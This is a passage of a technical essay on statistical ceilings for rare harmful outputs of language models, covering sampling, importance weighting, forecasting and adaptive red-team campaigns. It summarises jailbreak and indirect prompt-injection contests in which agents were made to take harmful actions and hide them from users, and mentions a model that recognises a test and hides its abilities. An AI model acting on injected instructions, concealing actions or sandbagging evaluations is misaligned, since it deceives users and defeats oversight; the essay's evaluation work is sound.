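We can still bound the rate per response if Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful. Each of the four flagged prompts then had one to five harmful answers, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. The rate per response also can't be higher than the rate per prompt, so the upper bound of 3.09% applies to both. If Anthropic instead flagged prompts by their average score, some unflagged prompts may also have had harmful answers, and these bounds no longer hold.

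Treating the 1,640 answers as independent trials would be wrong. According to Kaur, the card reports that about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt showed the problem, which suggests that answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated. A valid method is to score each prompt by its share of harmful answers and compute the KL bound from the 328 scores. The one-sided upper bound on the rate per response would be 1.6% with 4 harmful answers and 3.3% with 20. Anthropic could have settled which bound applies by publishing the number of harmful answers.

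Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how strongly the trials depended on one another.

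## Experiments that sample many answers to each prompt

Language models usually choose each word at random, using probabilities that depend on the text so far. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average, a test that samples one answer will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. If users send that prompt a million times, the model will give about 1,000 harmful answers.

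### Ten thousand answers per query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much a one-answer test can miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak text. They recorded each model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers per query. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

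| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per query.

The 74% counts queries that failed at least once, so it is a poor guide to how often each one fails. A query with a failure rate of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. Judge errors can also inflate the figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the queries that never produce a harmful answer would still appear to fail at least once. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges make mistakes. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B, so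 unless its error rate differs greatly between models, errors explain only a small part of the 74%.

The 0.030% ceiling for 10,000 clean trials applies to one query considered alone. To have 95% confidence that all 313 ceilings hold at once, a tester has to divide δ by 313, which raises the ceiling for a clean query to 0.087%.

Sampling more answers per query also provides little information about other queries. If a model had passed all 3.13 million trials, the upper bound on its average failure rate over the 313 queries would be about 1 in a million. But a tester who treats the queries as a random sample from a wider class has only 313 independent trials, and the upper bound for that class would be 0.95%.

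### Importance sampling

Drawing millions of answers is expensive, and most of them are refusals. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second model, the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model under test. The tester then corrects for this by giving each harmful answer a weight:

w = (probability of the answer under the target) / (probability under the proposal).

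If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the target and 1 in 100 under the proposal, its weight is 0.001. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the sampled harmful answers' weights divided by n, the total number of answers sampled. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average over repeated tests, provided the proposal can produce every harmful answer the target can. This is because an answer's probability under the proposal times its weight is its probability under the target, and adding these products over all possible harmful answers gives the target's failure rate. The tester needs both models' token probabilities to compute the weights.

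The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single answer would be enough to calculate it. Testers can't sample from this proposal in practice, so they look for one close to it.

Angell and colleagues report that their importance sampling estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. They checked the estimates against direct samples of 10,000 answers per query but left out queries for which direct sampling found no failures, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest failures. The direct estimates are also noisy at low rates. Even with ten failures in 10,000 answers, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%.

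*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) later found larger errors when it compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 answers for each method. Averaged over five runs, the method of Angell and colleagues missed the reference rate by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. The reference rate for illegal goods was 0.25%, and another method, Twisted SMC, estimated it as zero in every run. Liu and colleagues' own method had errors between 14% and 26%. It draws every word from the target model but periodically copies the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

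Estimates that take little compute also let testers compare different wordings of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one query about demeaning a person because of their gender, the estimated failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 with the worst paraphrase. They confirmed the general pattern by sampling 100 answers per query, where 11% of the original queries produced a harmful answer from this model, compared with 61% of the worst paraphrases. An upper bound on the failure rate for one wording can therefore be far too low for another wording of the same request.

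### Ceilings from weighted failures

An unbiased estimate can still be too low in any one test, so a tester who wants an upper bound on the failure rate needs a confidence bound. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply, because a harmless answer now counts as 0 and a harmful one counts as its weight w. If the tester knows a number W that no harmful answer's weight can exceed, dividing every outcome by W gives graded scores between 0 and 1. Both the KL bound and the empirical Bernstein bound apply to these scores, and multiplying the resulting upper bound by W gives an upper bound on the target's failure rate.

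Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers from the proposal, 500 of them are harmful, and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.05%. The ceiling depends heavily on W.

| Largest possible weight W | KL ceiling | Empirical Bernstein ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0539% | 0.0552% |
| 0.01 | 0.0687% | 0.0629% |
| 1 | 0.46% | 0.92% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 8.7% |

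For W = 0.01, half of the scaled scores are 0.1 and the rest are 0. Their mean is 0.05 and their variance is 0.0025, compared with 0.0475 for yes-or-no outcomes with the same mean. The empirical Bernstein bound uses this low variance and gives the lower ceiling, 0.0629%. A tester sampling directly would need about 105,000 answers to reach that ceiling at an observed rate of 0.05%.

For W = 0.001, every harmful answer has the largest possible weight, so the scaled scores are all 0 or 1 and the KL bound is lower. The KL bound is also lower for W = 1 and W = 10, because the scaled scores add up to 0.5 or less, far below the total of about 7 that the empirical Bernstein bound needs. Both ceilings for W = 1 are higher than the 0.30% that 1,000 clean answers from the target would give.

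The tester can't use the largest weight in the sample as W, because W must also bound the weights of harmful answers that the sample missed. The tester can guarantee a maximum by drawing each whole answer from the target with probability α and from the proposal otherwise. Every answer is then at least α times as likely as under the target alone, so no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 10%, W is 10 and the best ceiling in the example is 3.2%. About 100 of the 1,000 answers come directly from the target, and if all of those were harmless, they alone would give a lower ceiling of 2.95%.

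No other valid bound could do much better without more information about the proposal, because only the 100 direct answers can reveal harmful answers that the target gives and the proposal never does. (Mixing the two models at every token instead raises the guaranteed maximum to (1/α)^T for an answer of T tokens, which is too large to be useful for long answers.) To certify a lower ceiling, the tester would have to show that every possible harmful answer is much more likely under the proposal than under the target. Angell and colleagues report estimates without confidence bounds, so their 10- to 20-fold saving applies to estimating a rate, not to certifying a ceiling.

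### Weights with no known maximum

If the weights have no known maximum, neither bound gives a guarantee. Suppose the target gives one kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 answers, but the proposal gives it only once in a million, so its weight is 1,000. A test with 1,000 answers from the proposal misses it 99.9% of the time. If the other harmful answers are common under the proposal and have small weights, the estimate might stay near 0.01% in those tests, although the true rate is 0.11%. The estimator is still unbiased, because one test in 1,000 includes the heavily weighted answer, and the estimate then jumps to about 100%.

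The sample variance doesn't protect against this, because it is also low whenever the sample misses the answer. The empirical Bernstein bound normally allows for missed outcomes through its additive term, but that term is proportional to W, so it is infinite if W is infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against using the sample variance to judge whether an estimate has converged.

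They also prove how large the sample has to be. Let D be the KL divergence between the ideal proposal and the one the tester uses. Under conditions that often hold, an accurate estimate needs roughly e^D answers, or about 22,000 when D is 10. With far fewer, the estimate will probably be too low. If the tester samples from the target itself, D is ln(1/p) for a failure with rate p, so the estimate needs roughly 1/p answers.

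Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as the problem and the sample size n change together, the ratio of the estimate to the true rate p approaches 1 if and only if w/(np) approaches zero for harmful answers drawn from the target. This means that no single typical failure of the target may account for a large part of the estimate. A tester can't confirm this from the sample, because the condition also covers answers that the sample may have missed.

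Liu and colleagues tested two importance sampling methods designed to find stories above a high toxicity score, then reused the same samples with lower thresholds, so that more stories counted as toxic. At the original threshold, the estimates were within 8% of the reference rate. At the lowest threshold, they were about 60% too low, because the methods had rarely sampled the milder stories that now counted. A safety team that broadened its definition of harm and reused old samples would face the same error.

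### Rare outputs from random prompts

In the experiments so far, the prompt is fixed and the answer is random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the opposite case, in which the prompt is random and the model always gives its most probable next token. They define low-probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a formally defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by sampling. One reason to study very low rates is that a distribution broad enough to cover every input a model might receive gives most of those inputs a tiny probability.

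Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens or random English words. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest score. They ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each model and distribution to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method then had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Even if direct sampling found no events within that budget, the exact 95% upper bound would be about 1 in 22,000, higher than every rate in the experiment.

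Wu and Hilton compared two importance sampling methods, which search for inputs that trigger the token, with two methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to the rare event. Importance sampling was more accurate, but the extrapolation methods don't have to find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton explain that this would matter for a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but treating the hash as random makes the output's probability easy to estimate.

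Many of the estimates were exactly zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this adjustment with a score that can handle zeros and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. When the score penalizes both kinds of error about equally, the paper's own method, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare stages, often beats the better of the two extrapolation methods. When it penalizes underestimates much more, the extrapolation method can win because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is useful in a cautious audit, but the method provides no error probability δ, so its estimate can't serve as an upper confidence bound.

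### Lower bounds that hold with certainty

Nazeri and colleagues computed lower bounds on the failure rate for a single prompt. Their program searches the tree of possible answers, extends the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true failure rate must be at least this total, even if the search missed many harmful answers. The bound has no error probability δ, but it depends on the judge, which in this experiment was a list of forbidden terms.

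In a test of Llama-3.2-3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same budget produced about 70 answers, none of them harmful, which gave a two-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 5.2%. The true rate could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

A lower bound of 4 in 10 million refutes the claim that the model never gives a harmful answer to this prompt, or gives one less than once in 10 million answers. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model can't be certified as safe because they found harmful answers. That is true if "safe" means a failure rate of zero, but a rate of 4 in 10 million would easily meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. However, a small lower bound can't certify that the model meets such a limit, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. Certification requires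 an upper bound such as BEAVER's, which also counts the unexplored answers.

### Forecasts for larger deployments

A developer may have 1,000 test queries and expect 100,000 in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the failure rates of the test queries to predict how high the worst rate will be in the larger set. If r is a query's failure rate, they define its score as ψ = −ln(−ln r), which rises with r. According to extreme value theory, the upper tail of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

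ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Under this model, −ln r shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore fail about 1.7% of the time.

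Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking Claude models for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst rate among 90,000. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores were normally distributed, had larger errors on average. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but lower than the total probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled many answers to each query, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst failure rate would exceed 50%.

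In a related forecast, Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased queries to predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But nearly every original query had paraphrases in both groups, so this was easier than predicting failures on new requests.

Such a forecast estimates a typical value, not an upper confidence bound. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst failure rate were too low 34% of the time, while a 95% bound may be too low in at most 5% of tests. Their method provides no margin that a tester could widen to reach a chosen δ, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their largest extrapolations cover three orders of magnitude, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries a day.

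The forecast also relies on the tail continuing in a straight line beyond the data. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group that always produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the group entirely, in which case it has no effect on the fitted line. The exact binomial ceiling of 0.30% after 1,000 clean trials allows for such a group, which would account for about ten of the next 100,000 queries.

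## Campaigns that search for failures

In the tests described so far, the tester decided how to choose the prompts before testing began, but in a red-team campaign the next prompt depends on the last answer. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated campaign against AI agents in which a program reads a record of earlier attempts before writing each new one, and tries again only if the last attempt failed. Human testers also follow up near-misses and share what they find. They stop when they have found enough or the money runs out, and they test again after the developer has fixed something. These practices help testers find failures, but they break the assumptions behind the bounds.

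An attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, so the attack success rate is the observed failure rate on the prompts the attackers tried.

### Prompts that depend on earlier answers

Testers in an adaptive campaign change their prompts as they learn, so the campaign has no single failure rate p. Each attempt i has its own conditional failure probability pᵢ, the chance of a harmful answer given the prompt and everything that happened before the attempt. Testers can bound the average of these probabilities over n attempts with a variant of Chernoff's argument.

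1. Choose a number t > 0 before the campaign. After n attempts with k harmful answers, let W = exp((1 − e^(−t))(p₁ + … + pₙ) − tk). Before the first attempt, W is 1.
2. Let Xᵢ be 1 if attempt i gets a harmful answer and 0 if not. Given the past, e^(−tXᵢ) has mean 1 − pᵢ(1 − e^(−t)), which is at most exp(−pᵢ(1 − e^(−t))). On average, then, no attempt raises W, and the mean of W stays at or below 1.
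3. By Markov's inequality, W reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If it doesn't, taking logarithms gives

 average of the pᵢ ≤ (tk + L) / (n(1 − e^(−t))), with L = ln(1/δ) as before.

W is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value is never higher than its current value. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the testers may base each prompt on the full record. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) relies on the same property to let earlier results determine which option to test next and which results a person should check.

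When trials are independent, the average failure probability is a fixed number, and the proof of the KL bound uses the best t for that number. In an adaptive campaign, the average depends on how the campaign goes, so the tester must choose t beforehand. With t = 2, the upper bound on the average after 1,000 attempts is 0.35% if none succeeds and 1.50% if five do. With t = 1, the bounds are 0.47% and 1.26%.

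The bound applies only to the average failure probability of the prompts the campaign chose. If a team spends 1,000 attempts on prompts that never cause a failure, it gets a low and valid bound, even if a prompt it never tried would make the model fail every time. A team that finds a weak spot early and keeps exploiting it gets a high average for the same model.

Even the wording of the testers' instructions changes this average. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one attacking model 45 sets of instructions, adapted from five that real organizations had used. They kept the attack procedure and the judge the same and ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the target risk very broadly or very precisely than when the description was moderately specific. Success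 rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of it.

### Stopping early and reporting the best batch

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 3% and a tester draws 100 independent prompts. The batch has no failures with probability 0.97^100, or 4.8%, and the tester then reports a ceiling of 2.95%, which is below the true rate. A 95% bound allows this error up to 5% of the time. But a tester who runs five batches and reports only the best has a 1 − 0.952^5 ≈ 22% chance of reporting a false ceiling. With 20 batches the chance is 62%.

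The simplest remedy is to report all the trials together. At a true failure rate of 3%, five batches of 100 trials contain about 15 failures, which gives an exact upper bound of 4.6%. A tester who wants to report a single batch can divide δ by five, which raises the upper bound for a batch of 100 with no failures to 4.5%.

Stopping early causes the same problem within a single batch. Suppose the tester computes the exact 95% ceiling after every trial and stops as soon as it falls below 3%. This happens after 99 trials with no failures, 157 with one, or 208 with two. If the true rate is 3%, each of these results has a probability of just under 5%, but the tester has a 9.3% chance of getting at least one of them. A tester who can continue indefinitely is certain to get a false ceiling eventually.

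A confidence sequence prevents this. Kuchibhotla and Zheng define it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds one by dividing δ among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. After 1,000 trials, its two-sided Hoeffding interval has a margin of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a tester who fixed n in advance. Kuchibhotla and Zheng use "stitching", which widens the interval less. They group the sample sizes into stretches of increasing length and divide δ among the stretches instead of the individual sizes.

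The bound from W is already a confidence sequence. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to the whole campaign, so the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the bound still holds. The table lists one-sided 95% upper bounds after 1,000 trials.

| Harmful answers | Exact bound, n fixed in advance | Bound from W, t = 2 | Bound from W, t = 1 | Exact bound, δ divided among all n |
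|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.35% | 0.47% | 1.72% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.58% | 0.63% | 2.02% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.50% | 1.26% | 2.93% |

For rare failures, being free to stop at any time raises the ceiling by about a sixth to a quarter, using the better t in each row. With the simplest method, the ceiling for a clean test is nearly six times as high. With t = 1, W's ceiling never falls below 1.58 times the observed rate, however long the test, which is a weakness when failures are common. Averaging W over several values of t avoids this but loosens the bound slightly.

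Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (2026) also averages over several bet sizes in this way, but for a different purpose. It studies programs that improve themselves in rounds by comparing edited copies with the current version on a fixed set of tasks. The method stops each round as soon as it has enough scores to make a decision. In six recorded runs, it needed 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decisions.

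A tester who reports a ceiling only while the campaign has found no harmful answers can stop early without loosening the bound, because a very large t brings the bound from W down to about 3/n. But a single harmful answer then leaves the tester with no ceiling, as with the largest bets in the betting method, and starting a fresh batch would bring back the 22%.

### Retesting after a fix

Once a developer changes a model or its safeguards, earlier trials apply only to the old system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports red-team results for four successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the oldest system, then 2 in 226,000, 5 in 569,000 and 1 in 198,000 for the newest. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack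 that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An upper bound on the newest system's vulnerability rate can use only its own 198,000 queries, because the total of 21 in about 1.7 million combines results from four different systems.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the last result as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate so far. This differs from the failure rates bounded earlier because it divides attacks by queries, and a single attack has to get answers to several questions. The ranking is also uncertain. Even if we treat the queries as independent, when two equally vulnerable systems are tested with 569,000 and 198,000 queries and six vulnerabilities are found in total, the smaller test would find at most one about half the time. For the comparison with the oldest system, the corresponding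 chance is about 15%, which is better but still weak evidence of progress. The testers' questions and payments also changed over time.

The third system also shows how much a result depends on who does the testing. No one in Anthropic's bounty program found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

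Developers often retest with the prompts that worked before. If the new system refuses all of them, the developer knows that the fix works on those prompts, but the system may have learned to recognize only their wording. Some of the apparent improvement can also come from chance. An attack that works 30% of the time may enter the list after one success, and it will fail 70% of retests even without a fix. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks against the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, so up to half may have failed without any fix. A developer can measure the effect of a fix by running each old attack many times on both versions, but should draw new prompts to bound the new failure rate.

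A developer who keeps fixing and retesting until one round is clean has the same advantage as a tester who reports the best of several batches. Wang and colleagues handle this by giving each round its own error allowance, with the allowances adding up to at most δ. With four planned rounds and equal allowances, a clean round of 1,000 independent trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.44% instead of 0.30%.

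### Counting campaigns as trials

The bound from W allows for adaptive choice but covers only what happened in one campaign. Kaur argues that testers must count the whole campaign as one trial to learn how likely another campaign is to succeed. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the theory in their own favor.

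With the campaign as the unit, the binomial formulas apply again, but n is small. Ten independent campaigns without a success give a 95% ceiling of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, on the chance that another campaign succeeds. Lowering the ceiling below 5% takes 59 campaigns without a success, and lowering it below 1% takes 299. If the ten teams share their findings, their campaigns may count as only one trial, which gives a ceiling of 95%.

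The ceiling also applies only to similar campaigns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome. Ten campaigns by novices with an afternoon each could all find no failures even if an expert with a month were certain to find one.

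Some contests already report results by participant. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day contest with 217 active participants and 11 tasks. About 98% solved the first task and about 34% the last. If the participants worked separately, the upper bound on the chance that another participant of the same kind would solve the last task is about 40%.

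### Evidence from reference models

Kaur's odds calculation for clean benchmarks also works for clean campaigns, where it doesn't need a large n. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the evidence in bits, so one bit halves the odds.

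If a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and in a safe model with probability q₀ = 0.1, a clean result is 9 times as likely for the safe model, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over one of 1 in 1,000. But if q₀ is 0.85, five independent clean campaigns provide only 2.92 bits, and if q₀ equals q₁, they provide none. A high attack success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a campaign informative.

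To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model they know can produce the harmful output. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against these models. Measuring q₀ is harder because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptably safe.

The estimates of q₁ and q₀ also need confidence bounds. Suppose ten campaigns against the unsafe reference all succeed and ten against the safe one all fail. The 95% bounds are then q₁ ≥ 74% and q₀ ≤ 26%. If both hold, a clean campaign provides at least 1.5 bits of evidence, half as much as in Kaur's example. This figure assumes that the tested model resembles the references. If the model recognizes the test and hides its abilities, a campaign could fail where it would have succeeded against the unsafe reference, and the clean result would then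 provide less evidence than the formula gives.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers at the research group FAR.AI attacked four models using the same procedure under identical conditions. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two successes show that the procedure can find weaknesses, so its failure against the other two models is stronger evidence than it would be alone. As a positive control, however, two successes in two campaigns establish only that q₁ is at least 22%.

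At the other extreme, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. The systems can still be compared by how much effort it took to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the newer model took 40 times as much expert time to break.

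### When attack success rates can be compared

Many papers compare attack success rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are valid only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the test measures those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

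Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack and 31% for another. The study sampled 392 answers per request for the first attack and counted a success if the highest-scoring one was harmful, but it sampled only one answer per request for the second. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392, so the difference may come mostly from how successes were counted. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unmodified request in another study's public set, 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in that study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

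Errors by the judge can violate the second condition. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

(share of harmful answers it catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

In one of their examples, two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports rates of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, but 76% and 16% of the second model's. More trials would only make the false difference look more certain.

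Harmful answers that the judge misses are the most important judging errors for an upper bound on rare failures. If a judge catches only 76% of harmful answers, the tester has to divide the bound by 0.76, which raises it from 0.30% to 0.39% for 1,000 clean trials. Prompts can also be mislabeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test and found that answering would clearly violate the stated policy in only one case.

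Testers can reasonably run campaigns that only look for examples of harm, because a single confirmed failure proves that the model can fail, however they found it.

### What one public campaign can limit

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe is a good test of these ideas because it was large and they published detailed counts. Over three weeks, 464 participants tried to make AI agents carry out harmful actions by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and code. For an attack to succeed, the agent also had to hide what it had done from the user. The participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times.

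The headline rates range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are successes divided by all attempts, including those never submitted for judging. Across all models, the rate is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of submitted attempts. Both figures are valid, but a comparison with another contest has to use the same denominator.

About 60 of 12,000 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If someone had chosen t = 0.3 beforehand, the bound from W would put the average success probability of those attempts at at most about 0.68%. This bound would hold even if participants learned from each other, and the counts support no stronger general statement about how rarely the attacks worked.

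Dziemian and colleagues also give ordinary 95% intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools. These are too narrow for predicting other participants' success rates, because attempts by the same person resemble each other. Participants averaged 585 attempts each, so even a correlation of 0.01 between one person's attempts would make the interval 2.6 times as wide. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most models had 130 to 160 participants. If 130 people had worked independently and all had failed against a model, the upper bound on the next person's chance of success would still be 2.3%.

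Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the participants knew more about the agents' tasks than real attackers usually would. But better prompts could still succeed more often. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked against at least one model, the success rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five times each model's headline rate. They also warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment.

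An average failure rate also doesn't show how many kinds of harm attackers can cause. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, despite its 0.5% rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed repeatedly on every harmful behavior in the contest.

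## What would carry a bound from test prompts to deployment

A benchmark, a prompt generator or a red-team contest can bound the failure rate on the prompts it uses. To bound the rate in deployment as well, a tester needs an assumption about how deployment prompts relate to the test prompts. Without one, the only valid upper bound is 100%. Under the assumptions worked through below, 10,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of between 0.6% and 5.5% in deployment, compared with 0.03% on the test prompts.

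### A clean test with no further assumptions

Suppose a group of prompts, A, makes up a fraction a of deployed prompts, and the test distribution Q never draws from it. One model never gives a harmful answer. A second model behaves identically outside A but answers every prompt in A harmfully, so its deployed failure rate is a.

No test prompt comes from A, so the two models produce the same test results, and any method that computes a ceiling from those results gives both the same ceiling. A valid 95% ceiling must be at least a in 95% of tests of the second model, so it must also be at least a in 95% of tests of the first, even though the first is harmless. If the tester knows nothing about the deployment distribution P, a could be anything up to 1, and no ceiling below 100% is valid.

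The argument barely changes if Q draws from A very rarely. If one draw in a million comes from A, 10,000 trials miss A completely 99% of the time. Kaur uses this version, in which A can be arbitrarily rare in the test and almost universal in deployment.

A tighter bound on the test prompts doesn't carry over to deployment any better, because the KL, empirical Bernstein, Gaffke and betting bounds all use only the test results. Kotte certified error rates on one dataset and applied the same settings to another. The error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusted its threshold after each answer did no better at any of the seven step sizes tried. A third method, which received the correct answer to every question in the new data, certified none of the 16, avoiding false certificates because it used evidence from the new distribution.

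### A limit on how much more common a prompt can be

Let h(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x harmfully. The tested rate is the sum of Q(x)h(x) over all prompts, and the deployed rate is the sum of P(x)h(x). Suppose that no prompt is more than W times as likely in deployment as in the test, so P(x) ≤ W·Q(x) for every x. Replacing P(x) with W·Q(x) in the second sum gives

deployed rate ≤ W × tested rate.

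After 10,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the tested failure rate is 0.030%. With W = 20, the upper bound on the deployed rate is 0.60%. Both sums contain the same h(x), so the deployed bound also assumes that the model answers a prompt the same way whether or not it detects a test.

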